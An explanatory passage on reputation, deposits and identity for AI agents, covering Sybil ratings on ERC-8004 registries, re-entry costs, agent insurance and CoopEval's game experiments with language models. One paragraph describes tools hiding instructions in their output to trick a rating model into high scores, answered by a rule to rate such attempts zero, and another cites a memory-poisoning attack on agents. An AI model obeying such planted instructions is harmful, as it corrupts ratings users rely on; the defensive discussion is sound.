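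A dealer who sells $1,000 of postcards a month would therefore lose about $81 a month if he had to trade under a new name. If he could never rebuild his reputation and d were 0.9 per month, the threat of losing it would deter a fraud worth up to $729, provided buyers were certain to find out. In practice he could rebuild it, so the deterrent is smaller. The estimate is also based on only one dealer selling one kind of collectible.

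The second experiment compared new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative ratings made no difference to the price. In a 2003 working paper, Resnick and colleagues called this surprising, since these sellers had few positive ratings to offset the bad ones. One possible reason is that buyers already distrusted newcomers, so they learned little from a complaint. If so, a new seller would have little to lose from a few early frauds, and negative ratings would start to hurt only after the seller had built a good record.

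These results concern sellers, whereas a personal agent usually acts for a buyer. Buyers compare sellers before choosing one, so a better reputation attracts customers and lets a seller charge more. Restaurants seldom choose among guests. They take whoever books, except on busy nights, and a half-empty restaurant has good reason to seat a guest with a poor record. A guest's reputation therefore matters mainly when it is bad enough for restaurants to refuse her, or good enough to earn her something, such as a table that restaurants hold back for reliable guests.

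Buyers also leave fewer traces of bad behaviour than sellers do. A buyer notices when a postcard they paid for never arrives. A restaurant can see a no-show, but someone who hoards reservations and cancels in time looks like any other guest. A shared record would expose the hoarder only if it also included cancellations and booking times.

### Dishonest and retaliatory ratings

When two parties rate each other, fear of retaliation can distort both records. A guest may keep quiet about a bad meal for fear of a bad report in return, and a restaurant may ignore a no-show for the same reason. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels examined this kind of reciprocity in a 2013 paper. Gatta and colleagues cite it among research showing that reciprocity, timing and strategy shape the feedback people give. A platform can make retaliation harder by hiding both ratings until both sides have posted or a deadline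 has passed. Hiding ratings doesn't stop a restaurant from punishing a guest for something else, such as sending an agent that compares the restaurant's prices with a competitor's.

Software can also write the reports. Cairn has an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code in which a small AI model reads the result of each tool call and rates the tool. This costs very little and avoids the usual shortage of people willing to write reviews. But whoever controls the tool also controls some of the text the model reads, and could hide instructions in it to give a high rating. Chard and colleagues tell the model to respond to any such attempt with a rating of zero.

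They also simulated the effect of liars on Cairn's formula, with a 5 in place of the 3. Some of the simulated agents were slanderers, which gave every other agent the worst rating. While slanderers were a minority, the system wrongly condemned almost no honest agents. As the number of slanderers approached the number of honest raters, it condemned nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised one another and criticised everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. The formula limits the effect of one report, but it doesn't distinguish a hundred honest reports from a hundred false ones, so the number of identities a liar can create matters more than the exact formula.

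The simulations also showed that refusing to deal with badly rated agents can make liars harder to detect. When agents picked partners at random, the scores identified the persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00 (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed liars and false accusations). When agents dealt only with partners that scored at least 0.5 with some confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because agents had stopped dealing with the suspects and so produced no evidence against them. A group of restaurants that refused every low-scoring guest could face the same problem, especially if old reports faded quickly. They could avoid it by still accepting such guests on stricter terms.

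Platforms already have data on agents' popularity, but a study of Moltbook, the forum for agents, suggests that upvotes would be a poor basis for deciding whom to trust. Chard and colleagues had an AI model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents there. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes or "karma" points. They reflect one model's view of the comments, though a second model largely agreed, and they don't measure whether the agents treated anyone badly.

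### ERC-8004

On OpenTable, one company decides who can report a guest and what counts as a no-show. *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to let agents from different organisations check one another without any such company. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, and nobody can later delete it. The standard defines three registries:

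- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner holds the identity as a token and can transfer it to someone else.
- The **reputation registry** stores ratings. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and those the owner has authorised to run it.
- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by a validator who repeats the task and loses money if its verdict is wrong.

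The first two have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. The third had barely begun when *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) recorded the first 980 ratings, from 197 addresses.

The standard is mainly designed for clients to rate agents that sell services. But a restaurant could also rate a personal agent that had made a booking, if the agent had registered. Owners can transfer identities, so they could sell one with a good record.

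Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined how people were using the registries. They collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on fees and payments. They found 173,473 registered agents in total.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
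|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

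Most of the registered agents were placeholders. The remaining 3 to 15 per cent had only declared a service at some address, which doesn't show that the service worked. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts them at more than 550,000 by October.

The ratings were hard to compare. One tag on Base held revenue figures, which averaged about 1,640, while other tags held scores out of 100 or yes-or-no answers. On Ethereum, reviewers using the tag "review" gave some scores out of 5 and others out of 100. An average across these has no clear meaning.

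It is also very easy to change. The registry calculates a plain average and accepts values of almost any size. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n+1)·τ − n·m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack, but an attacker could still post several top ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more at 100 to reach 90. On Base, those ten would cost about 2.7 cents in total, since each rating costs only the network's fee. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs just one more at 100 to reach 90.

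These costs apply to anyone who averages all the ratings. The standard warns against doing that and is designed for users to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that nobody has yet built a service to identify which reviewers are worth counting.

The sums at stake are small too. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score, but hardly enough to make fraud worthwhile. The registries haven't yet faced attackers who could make much money.

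### How certain the Sybil figures are

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as suspected Sybils when the first payments to their blockchain addresses could be traced back to a common source. A new address needs some of the network's currency to pay its first fee, and the ledger shows which address sent it. If one address first funded reviewer A on Base and reviewer B on Ethereum, the researchers put both in the same group.

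A shared source of funds is evidence of common control but doesn't prove it, because thousands of unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first funds from the same address. Xiong and colleagues excluded funds from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they don't estimate how many honest reviewers the method flags. The method can also miss Sybils, for example if their controller funds each one from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore best read as the proportion of reviewers suspected of being Sybils.

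The behaviour of some groups makes the suspicion much stronger. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the network's total, and gave a score of 70 in nearly three-quarters of these ratings. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten different agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way. Xiong and colleagues had to trace this group separately because their main method excludes funding from smart contracts.

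The motive for suspect ratings is often unclear. On Ethereum, they look like promotion. They affected 81 per cent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, and where other ratings remained, removing the suspect ones lowered the median agent's score by about 16 points. On BNB Smart Chain, however, removing them raised scores. On Base, they covered nearly all rated agents, including thousands with no description, for which praise would not attract customers. Xiong and colleagues think these patterns fit automated rating better than independent reviews, but that doesn't mean every suspect rating was meant to deceive buyers.

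Over 98 per cent of ratings on each network came with no evidence of a payment or a task, and 94 per cent of reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of payment that agents use there. Yet flagged reviewers left 92.6 per cent of the few ratings on Base that did claim a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that users can learn nothing from a claim of payment, because reviewers can enter whatever they like.

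But the published counts imply that at least 612 of the 713 flagged ratings that claimed a payment cited a real transfer on the ledger. Some reviewers may have cited other people's payments or paid an accomplice, and others may have been real customers whom the method flagged by mistake. The data can't separate these cases, because nearly all the payments went through one shared account that doesn't show which agent was finally paid.

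### Making false ratings expensive

Xiong and colleagues propose changes to the standard that address each weakness. They would make ratings comparable by giving every tag a fixed unit and range, and by creating one tag for overall ratings. This would be straightforward and would keep revenue from being mixed with scores out of 100, but it wouldn't stop anyone from submitting false ratings on the correct scale.

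The proposal would also replace the average with a median, or with an average that drops extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker has to control about half the ratings to set the median as he likes, which would be difficult in an honest market. But if the flags are even roughly right, Sybils already write over 90 per cent of the ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain. The proposal would therefore also limit the combined influence of all reviewers with a common funder. This limit would have the same errors as the method for finding Sybils, so honest customers of one exchange might be counted together as one reviewer.

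Another proposal is to accept a rating only if the registry has verified that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. An attacker could still have his own Sybil accounts pay his agent, and he would lose only the fees, since the payments would come back to him.

The last proposal therefore makes influence cost more as the stakes rise, either by requiring a deposit that false reviewers forfeit or by giving more weight to reviewers who have spent more. Spending is a useful measure only if attackers can't pay themselves. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by counting only connections that run through sellers a buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. Another customer of that service has paid it $8 and has paid $8 to a map service the buyer has never tried. These payments form a path from the buyer to the map service. In the simplest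 version of the method, the path adds no more to the map service's rating than the smallest payment along it, which is $4.

An attacker who owns a bad map service can create a thousand fake customers for it, but they don't raise its rating until they also pay the translation service, and he doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the map service's rating can never exceed what he spends on these payments, however many identities he creates. The proof assumes that he doesn't own any of the sellers the buyer already uses.

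A test of the idea used payments made through x402, a system for very small payments, by 813 buyers who later tried a new seller. The best version put the seller they actually chose at the top of the list for 22.8 per cent of buyers, compared with 23.2 per cent for the usual method, which counts how many of a seller's customers the buyer shares. But putting a fake seller at the top of all 813 lists would cost $8,259 under the best version, about a fifth of everything those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the usual method.

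The method gives weaker protection to a single rich target. Reaching the top of the biggest spender's list would cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. Sellers that nobody in the buyer's network has tried get no rating, so honest newcomers start at a disadvantage. The test also measures only whether the method predicts what buyers will choose, not whether sellers treat them well.

Zhang and colleagues limit the money at risk instead of trying to perfect reputation scores. In AgentValve, each agent extends a fixed dollar amount of trust to others it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from payer to recipient have enough unused capacity. All the fake sellers together can never hold more of honest buyers' money than the trust honest agents have extended to them. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within that limit. The system needs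 a few trustworthy agents to start from.

A complaint in AgentValve permanently uses up the trust that supported the payment, so buyers can harm honest sellers by making false complaints. AgentValve therefore limits how much trust between honest agents a buyer's complaints can destroy, in proportion to what the buyer has already paid honest sellers. If chains of trust can have at most four links, an attacker who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of this trust.

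Free restaurant bookings don't leave a trail of payments, so neither method would work for them directly. But a booking platform has a record of who booked where, so it can reject a report from any restaurant the guest didn't book. It can also identify its restaurants and limit each one to a single report per visit, which makes it hard to create a thousand false witnesses. These checks wouldn't stop a real restaurant from lying about a guest who did book. Under Cairn's formula, one such report would lower the score of a guest with ten perfect ratings from 0.82 to 0.77, but it would put a newcomer with no ratings below 0.5.

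## New identities, entry costs and deposits

A ban has little effect on a user who can open a new account the next day. The student who resold restaurant reservations used aliases and fake phone numbers, and an agent can fill in a sign-up form as easily as a booking form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that tracking agents' past conduct works only if their identities persist, since they can otherwise return under new ones.

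### The re-entry condition

Let k be the re-entry cost, which is everything a banned user pays to get back to where she was. It includes the phone number or card for a new account and any standing she has to rebuild. Suppose her agent always hoards tables, and each time the platform catches it she pays k and carries on. In the earlier notation,

D = v + g + d·(1−p)·D + d·p·(D−k), so D = (v+g−d·p·k)/(1−d)

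Cooperating is worth C = v/(1−d) as before, so it is at least as good when g ≤ d·p·k. If k is more than the account is worth, she won't come back, and the original limit applies. Both cases fit in one condition:

g ≤ d·p × (the smaller of k and v/(1−d))

If access is worth $10 a period, d = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the option to open a new account for $5 cuts the limit from $18 to $0.90.

Better detection hardly helps, because even catching every defection would raise the limit only to $4.50. Sharing bans with other platforms adds nothing if one new phone number lets her rejoin them all. Cheap re-entry does protect users the platform bans by mistake. If it wrongly bans 5 per cent of cooperating users each period, an account is worth about $98 when re-entry costs $5, compared with $69 when bans are permanent.

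To deter a defection that gains $5, k has to be about $28. The platform could charge that much for an account or give new accounts worse service. If access is worth only $4 a period for the first five periods, a returning user loses about $25 on top of the $5. This deters established users more than recent arrivals, who have little standing to lose. Honest newcomers also bear the cost.

### Why newcomers pay dues

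In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask how much of this burden a community could avoid. They model a large group whose members meet at random each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each period a share α of members leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what any pseudonym has done, but anyone can take a new pseudonym for free.

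If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous period, and full cooperation would be stable. If new names are free, a member can cheat, change names and be treated as a newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation after any defection is as fragile here as in Kandori's model. Suspending cooperation temporarily doesn't help in a large group either, because someone defects by mistake in almost every period.

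Cooperation survives if newcomers must cooperate with veterans, who may defect against them. From the next period, the newcomer counts as a veteran. Cheating and then changing names is no longer worthwhile, because the cheat becomes a newcomer again. Veterans don't need to defect every time. If a tenth of members are new each period, the paper's formula implies that defecting in about 58 per cent of these meetings is enough.

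These dues reduce the group's average payoff by α/(2−α), where α is the share of members who are new each period. If a tenth are new, the group loses about 5 per cent. A newcomer then expects to lose about one unit in her first period, out of the ten she would otherwise earn over her membership, and to recover about half of it later from other newcomers. If a quarter are new, the group loses 14 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group where members occasionally make mistakes, so it is rational to distrust newcomers even when nearly all of them are honest.

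Real communities collect dues by giving newcomers worse terms than established members. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. A booking platform could similarly reserve its Friday tables for established guests. Friedman and Resnick find that such dues waste less than making newcomers start with small dealings, because somebody else gains what the newcomer loses.

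An entry fee is a more direct form of dues, but people differ in how much a fee matters to them. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy members feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor members do. Deterring the wealthy would require a fee of about 111 units, but a poor member gains only ten units from joining. In the booking example, a $28 fee would turn away a tourist who wanted a single dinner worth $10 to her.

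### One pseudonym per person

Friedman and Resnick's solution is a pseudonym that its owner can't replace. Like the issuer of a personhood credential, an intermediary certifies at most one per person, but here the limit applies separately to each setting, such as a game server or a group of support forums. The intermediary certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope, where carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside.

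Members can then trust a newcomer who uses such a pseudonym, because she can't escape the consequences of cheating. Members defect against anyone who uses an ordinary, replaceable name, so honest people have no reason to choose one. Nobody has to pay dues, and the only defections left are mistakes and the punishments that follow them.

Punishments can also be much milder. If a user can't return early, the three-period suspension in the booking example, with its limit of about $4.90, deters more than a lifetime ban that she can escape for $5. A mistaken suspension also does less harm than a mistaken lifetime ban.

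The community still has to decide how much one setting covers. Friedman and Resnick explain that a broader setting makes people more accountable but also connects activities they may want to keep apart. For example, a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous forum may not want other sites to recognise her. A city's booking services could share one setting that excludes its pharmacies. Competing issuers would have to share lists of who already has a pseudonym, and even then someone determined to collect several could borrow a friend's identity.

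### How a good reputation can tempt its owner

An agent with a long good record loses more by starting again under a new identity, but the record can also give it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that provides a service and handles its clients' money. The amount of business it gets depends on its reputation score and on how much evidence supports that score, which they call maturity. In their numerical examples, score and maturity both run from 0 to 1 and business is the square root of their product, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.01 attracts only a tenth of the maximum business.

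An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future score. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the client money it holds, pays k to re-enter, and starts again with a poor reputation. Gatta and colleagues define the agent's temptation as the value of cheating now minus the value of staying honest, including the later consequences of each choice. The agent cheats if its temptation is positive.

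If reputation changes extremely slowly, there is a simple formula for temptation. Let B be the agent's current business and B₀ the business of a newcomer. When honesty is the better choice after re-entry,

temptation = θ·B − k + d·f·B₀/(1−d) − f·B/(1−d)

The first three terms are the money taken, the re-entry cost and the value of starting again. The last term is the honest income the agent gives up.

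Gatta and colleagues set f at 6 per cent and θ at 70 per cent. Suppose a perfect reputation brings in $1,000 of business a period, a new identity brings in $10, re-entry costs $50, and d is 0.9. The last column shows the effect of a stake, a deposit of 10 per cent of the agent's business that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up the stake costs 3 per cent a period.

| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating | Temptation | Temptation with a 10% stake |
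|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 | −$25 | −$39 |
| $400 | $240 | $235 | −$5 | −$33 |
| $600 | $360 | $375 | +$15 | −$27 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | +$55 | −$15 |

Without a stake, the agents with the best reputations cheat while those with less business stay honest, because each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to what an agent can take but only 60 cents to the value of its future fees. More generally, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ, the amount an agent can take per dollar of business, is greater than f/(1−d), the value of its future fees per dollar of business. If d were 0.95, each extra dollar of business would add $1.20 to the value of future fees, and a better reputation would make cheating less tempting.

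The formula holds reputation fixed, so a newcomer never rebuilds it. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, the formula was nearly exact if each period moved the score and maturity 0.1 per cent of the way towards their new values. As that rate rose towards 20 per cent, the formula became less accurate, and at some reputation levels temptation no longer rose with reputation.

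Gatta and colleagues also compare an offender that has to start again under a new identity with one that keeps its identity and takes a bad rating. Suppose the rating lowers a perfect score to 0.9 and leaves maturity unchanged. The agent's business then falls from $1,000 to about $949, whereas a new identity would bring in only $10. They prove that, for a given value of future business, cheating becomes more attractive as the agent keeps more of its record afterwards.

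One more bad rating barely changes the average of a long record, so it is a weak punishment for theft. A platform would do better to cancel the offender's record once it has established serious misconduct. It should still treat unproven complaints cautiously, because a false one could destroy an honest agent's business.

### What a stake costs honest agents

At full reputation, an agent that cheats forfeits its 10 per cent stake, which is $100. The stake also lowers an honest agent's income from $60 to $57 a period, a loss of 5 per cent of its fees. A stake of about 8 per cent would be just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Deterring an agent that cared nothing about the future would take a stake of about 61 per cent, so most of the deterrence here still comes from reputation.

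A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents never put in more effort when the stake increases, and may put in less, because each dollar of business earns them less. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents, though under the paper's assumptions it never turns an honest agent into a cheat. Paying interest on stakes would reduce the cost of tying up money.

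These results also assume that an agent that cheats always loses its stake. If clients could prove only half of all thefts, a 10 per cent stake would deter theft no more than a 5 per cent stake that the agent was sure to lose, which is too small.

### Deposits for buyers

The model describes a seller of services, whose incentives differ from those of a diner using a personal agent. A good record doesn't lead the diner to eat out more often, and holding two spare tables is worth about the same to her whatever her reputation. She also doesn't handle other people's money. Her temptation to defect would grow as her record improved only if the record gave her something to exploit, such as permission to book for twenty people without a deposit.

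The agent's operator fits the model better. A good reputation brings it customers and access to sites, and it could exploit that access by letting all its users hoard on New Year's Eve. The most it could gain from this is what users will pay for the service, rather than the value of the money it holds for them.

Deposits can still work for diners. Suppose the platform holds a deposit z and keeps it when it catches a user hoarding. If a new account costs less than the old one was worth, the limit becomes

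g ≤ p·(z + d·k)

With the earlier numbers, a deposit of $20.50 deters a user from defecting for a $5 gain. For a tourist who will never use the platform again, the second term is zero, and a $25 deposit is enough. Unlike a ban, which threatens only future bookings, a deposit puts at risk money the user has already paid. It therefore works on strangers, and on people with unlimited identities if each booking requires its own deposit.

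Mistakes also cost honest users money. If the platform wrongly penalises 5 per cent of cooperators, it needs a deposit of about $29 to deter the same gain. An honest user then expects to lose about $1.44 a period in forfeited deposits, or about 14 per cent of the $10 that access is worth to her.

Unlike a fee, a deposit comes back to everyone who behaves well, but someone has to decide who misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because they expected internet users to distrust any central authority that made this decision.

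### Letting software judge the claim

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, tried to make that decision largely automatic. Their system works as follows:

1. An operator registers a rule that software can check, sets a payout for breaking it, and deposits money with a program on a blockchain.
2. While the agent works, software records its actions and sends the user signed codes computed from the record, which would expose any later change to it.
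3. Someone who believes the agent broke the rule files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The operator has three days to give the record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the codes, the claimant wins.
5. If the record shows a violation, the claimant receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the operator receives the bond.

One available rule caps how often an agent performs an action. A promise to follow it could have limited how often Instinct checked Resy for tables.

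On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the agent had recorded the user's permission only in ordinary conversation, which the software couldn't check. When Hua and colleagues made agents record permissions and other key facts in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8 per cent. The false-positive rate rose from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent.

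Those errors would make false claims profitable if the bond were too small. At a false-positive rate of 7.4 per cent, someone who challenged honest sessions at random would make money unless the bond was more than about 8 per cent of the payout. But the bond also discourages honest claimants, who risk losing it if the verifier fails to detect the violation.

This system would often miss hoarding. A user who books through three operators leaves three separate records, each showing only one table. She also has no reason to report an agent for hoarding on her behalf, so restaurants would have to file the claims. Hua and colleagues' framework lets any registered party to a session file a claim, although their implementation pays the user. The framework depends on operators installing the recording software honestly.

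An operator's deposit may also run out. In Hua and colleagues' example, the reserve covers ten successful claims, and later claimants wait until the operator tops it up. Insurers could provide more money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes underwriters for AI agents and compares them with the insurers behind performance bonds, which pay out when a building contractor fails to deliver. A diner who couldn't afford a deposit might pay an insurer a small premium to guarantee it, if the insurer could judge how likely she was to hoard.

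### Is it still the same agent?

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation can't work for AI agents because nothing about an agent stays the same long enough to have a reputation. An operator can replace any part of an agent, such as its model, prompt, tools or memory, without changing its name, so old ratings may be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

They describe three ways to escape a bad record or misuse a good one. An operator can change what runs behind a well-rated name, or discard a badly rated agent and start a fresh copy. Someone can also imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation, then change how the imitation behaves.

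Punishment may not change the agent's behaviour either. People remember being shut out and try to avoid it happening again, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. An agent told that it is being punished may sound sorry, but only until somebody clears its context. Notes in an external memory last longer, but operators can erase them and attackers can add false ones. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that added false notes with 98.2 per cent success.

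Friedman and Resnick proved that when pseudonyms are free, a group can still keep most of its cooperation by distrusting newcomers. It loses about 5 per cent when a tenth of members are new each period. Hu and colleagues overstate the effect of free pseudonyms when they write that Friedman and Resnick proved cooperation collapses.

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with technical controls that monitor agents and stop them when they misbehave. One proposal ties an agent's identity to its exact configuration and resets its reputation whenever its model, prompt, tools or memory changes. Applied strictly, this would reset a personal agent's reputation each time it remembered a user's favourite restaurant. It would also penalise operators for releasing safer versions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't settled how fine-grained such a system should be.

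### Holding the user or operator responsible

The natural reply is to attach the record and the loss to the user or the operator. Hu and colleagues accept that sanctioning operators works for today's services, whose operators can be identified. For personal agents, holding the user responsible answers much of the objection. A hoarder can be deterred even if her agent fears nothing and forgets the loss, because she chooses the setting, pays the deposit and remembers losing it.

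Her record also remains informative when the software changes, as long as it concerns her own choices. If she tells three different agents to hold spare tables, she will probably tell a fourth. The software determined how often Instinct checked Resy, so that behaviour belongs on the operator's record. The operator's record remains useful after an update because the same company still decides what to release. Hu and colleagues explain that corporate reputations work because shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company loses its good name, which is also true of companies that run agents.

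Penalising users is less fair and less useful when they don't control the agent's conduct, as in the investor's case. Hu and colleagues warn that as agents delegate to other agents, people increasingly take the blame for actions they didn't understand or control. A delegation credential can show what the user authorised, which helps a site decide whether to penalise the user or the operator.

Operators can also escape penalties by starting again under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that returns with fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which its owners set up to avoid the liabilities of an old one. The re-entry condition applies to operators too. Starting again would be expensive for an operator with 10,000 paying customers, but not for one with a web domain and three customers.

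The reply fails if nobody is responsible for the agent. Hu and colleagues note that some agents on blockchains already control their own funds. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have always acted through people whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes act without such a person.

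*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. It would have a registered name and identifiable assets, so that an injured party would know whom to sue (*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May 2026 to create companies run entirely by AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance.

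Without waiting for such laws, a restaurant can refuse any agent that neither identifies a responsible user or operator nor pays a deposit. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make it unprofitable to create many false identities, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and leaves agents as changeable as before. That objection matters less to a restaurant left with an empty table, because it can keep the $25 deposit even if the agent that made the booking no longer exists.

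## Experiments on how AI agents respond to these incentives

Users and operators decide how an agent behaves in general, but the underlying model makes many of the choices in each task, so bans, records and deposits will work better if the model takes them into account. Researchers have tested whether language models do this by having them play social dilemmas for points. The broadest comparison is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models under four arrangements that can make cooperation advantageous.

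### Six models and four dilemmas

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told each one to maximise its own points. They called the moves A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the models would be less likely to repeat strategies they had memorised. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

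- In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
- In the **public goods game**, three players each have 1 point to keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player gets back only half of each point contributed.
- In the **traveller's dilemma**, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise the lower number counts for both, and 2 points move from the player who picked higher to the one who picked lower.
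- In the **trust game**, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they don't.

The newer models defected almost every time when nothing was added to the games. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others took advantage of this. It averaged 0.72 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than it would have got if all the models had always defected.

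In two of the arrangements, a player's choices can affect later rounds. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.

### Mediation and contracts

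The other two arrangements work within a single round. A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. If one of them defects independently instead, the mediator defects for the other, and both get 1. Neither player therefore gains by defecting independently, and nobody can exploit a player who delegates. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes.

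A contract attaches payments to players' moves and takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. The table shows what a player gets for each move.

| Player's move | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
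| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating without the contract, whatever the other player does, but one point less with it. The payment has the same effect as a deposit that a hoarder forfeits, except that the payment goes to the player who was harmed.

Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, all the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did.

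### How well each arrangement worked

The next table converts the average payoffs in CoopEval to a common scale, where 0 per cent is what players get if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the first two columns, the figure is also roughly the share of cooperative moves.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
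|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed than when the same players kept meeting. This counts against shared records, which are meant to deter an agent from cheating a restaurant it will never visit again. Contracts did best on average, possibly because they change the payoff of the current move, so a model doesn't have to work out how others will treat it later.

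Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model in one game.

### What rational players could have achieved

CoopEval's main theorem is that under each arrangement, rational players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-off game. In these four games, that includes full cooperation. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the theorem holds only if another round is likely enough.

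In the proof, all players play their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they go back to the worse equilibrium. This threat is credible because once the others have gone back, no player gains by being the only one to do otherwise.

If partners change, the plan needs labels like those in Kandori's model. Everyone starts as "good", and a player becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good partner. To apply the labels, a player must know whom its partner defected against and whether that player was good, so the theorem uses the fuller records. For the three-round records in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues rely on a weaker result, in which players may depend on threats they would not want to carry out.

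A selfish player can therefore have good reason to cooperate, but universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four arrangements.

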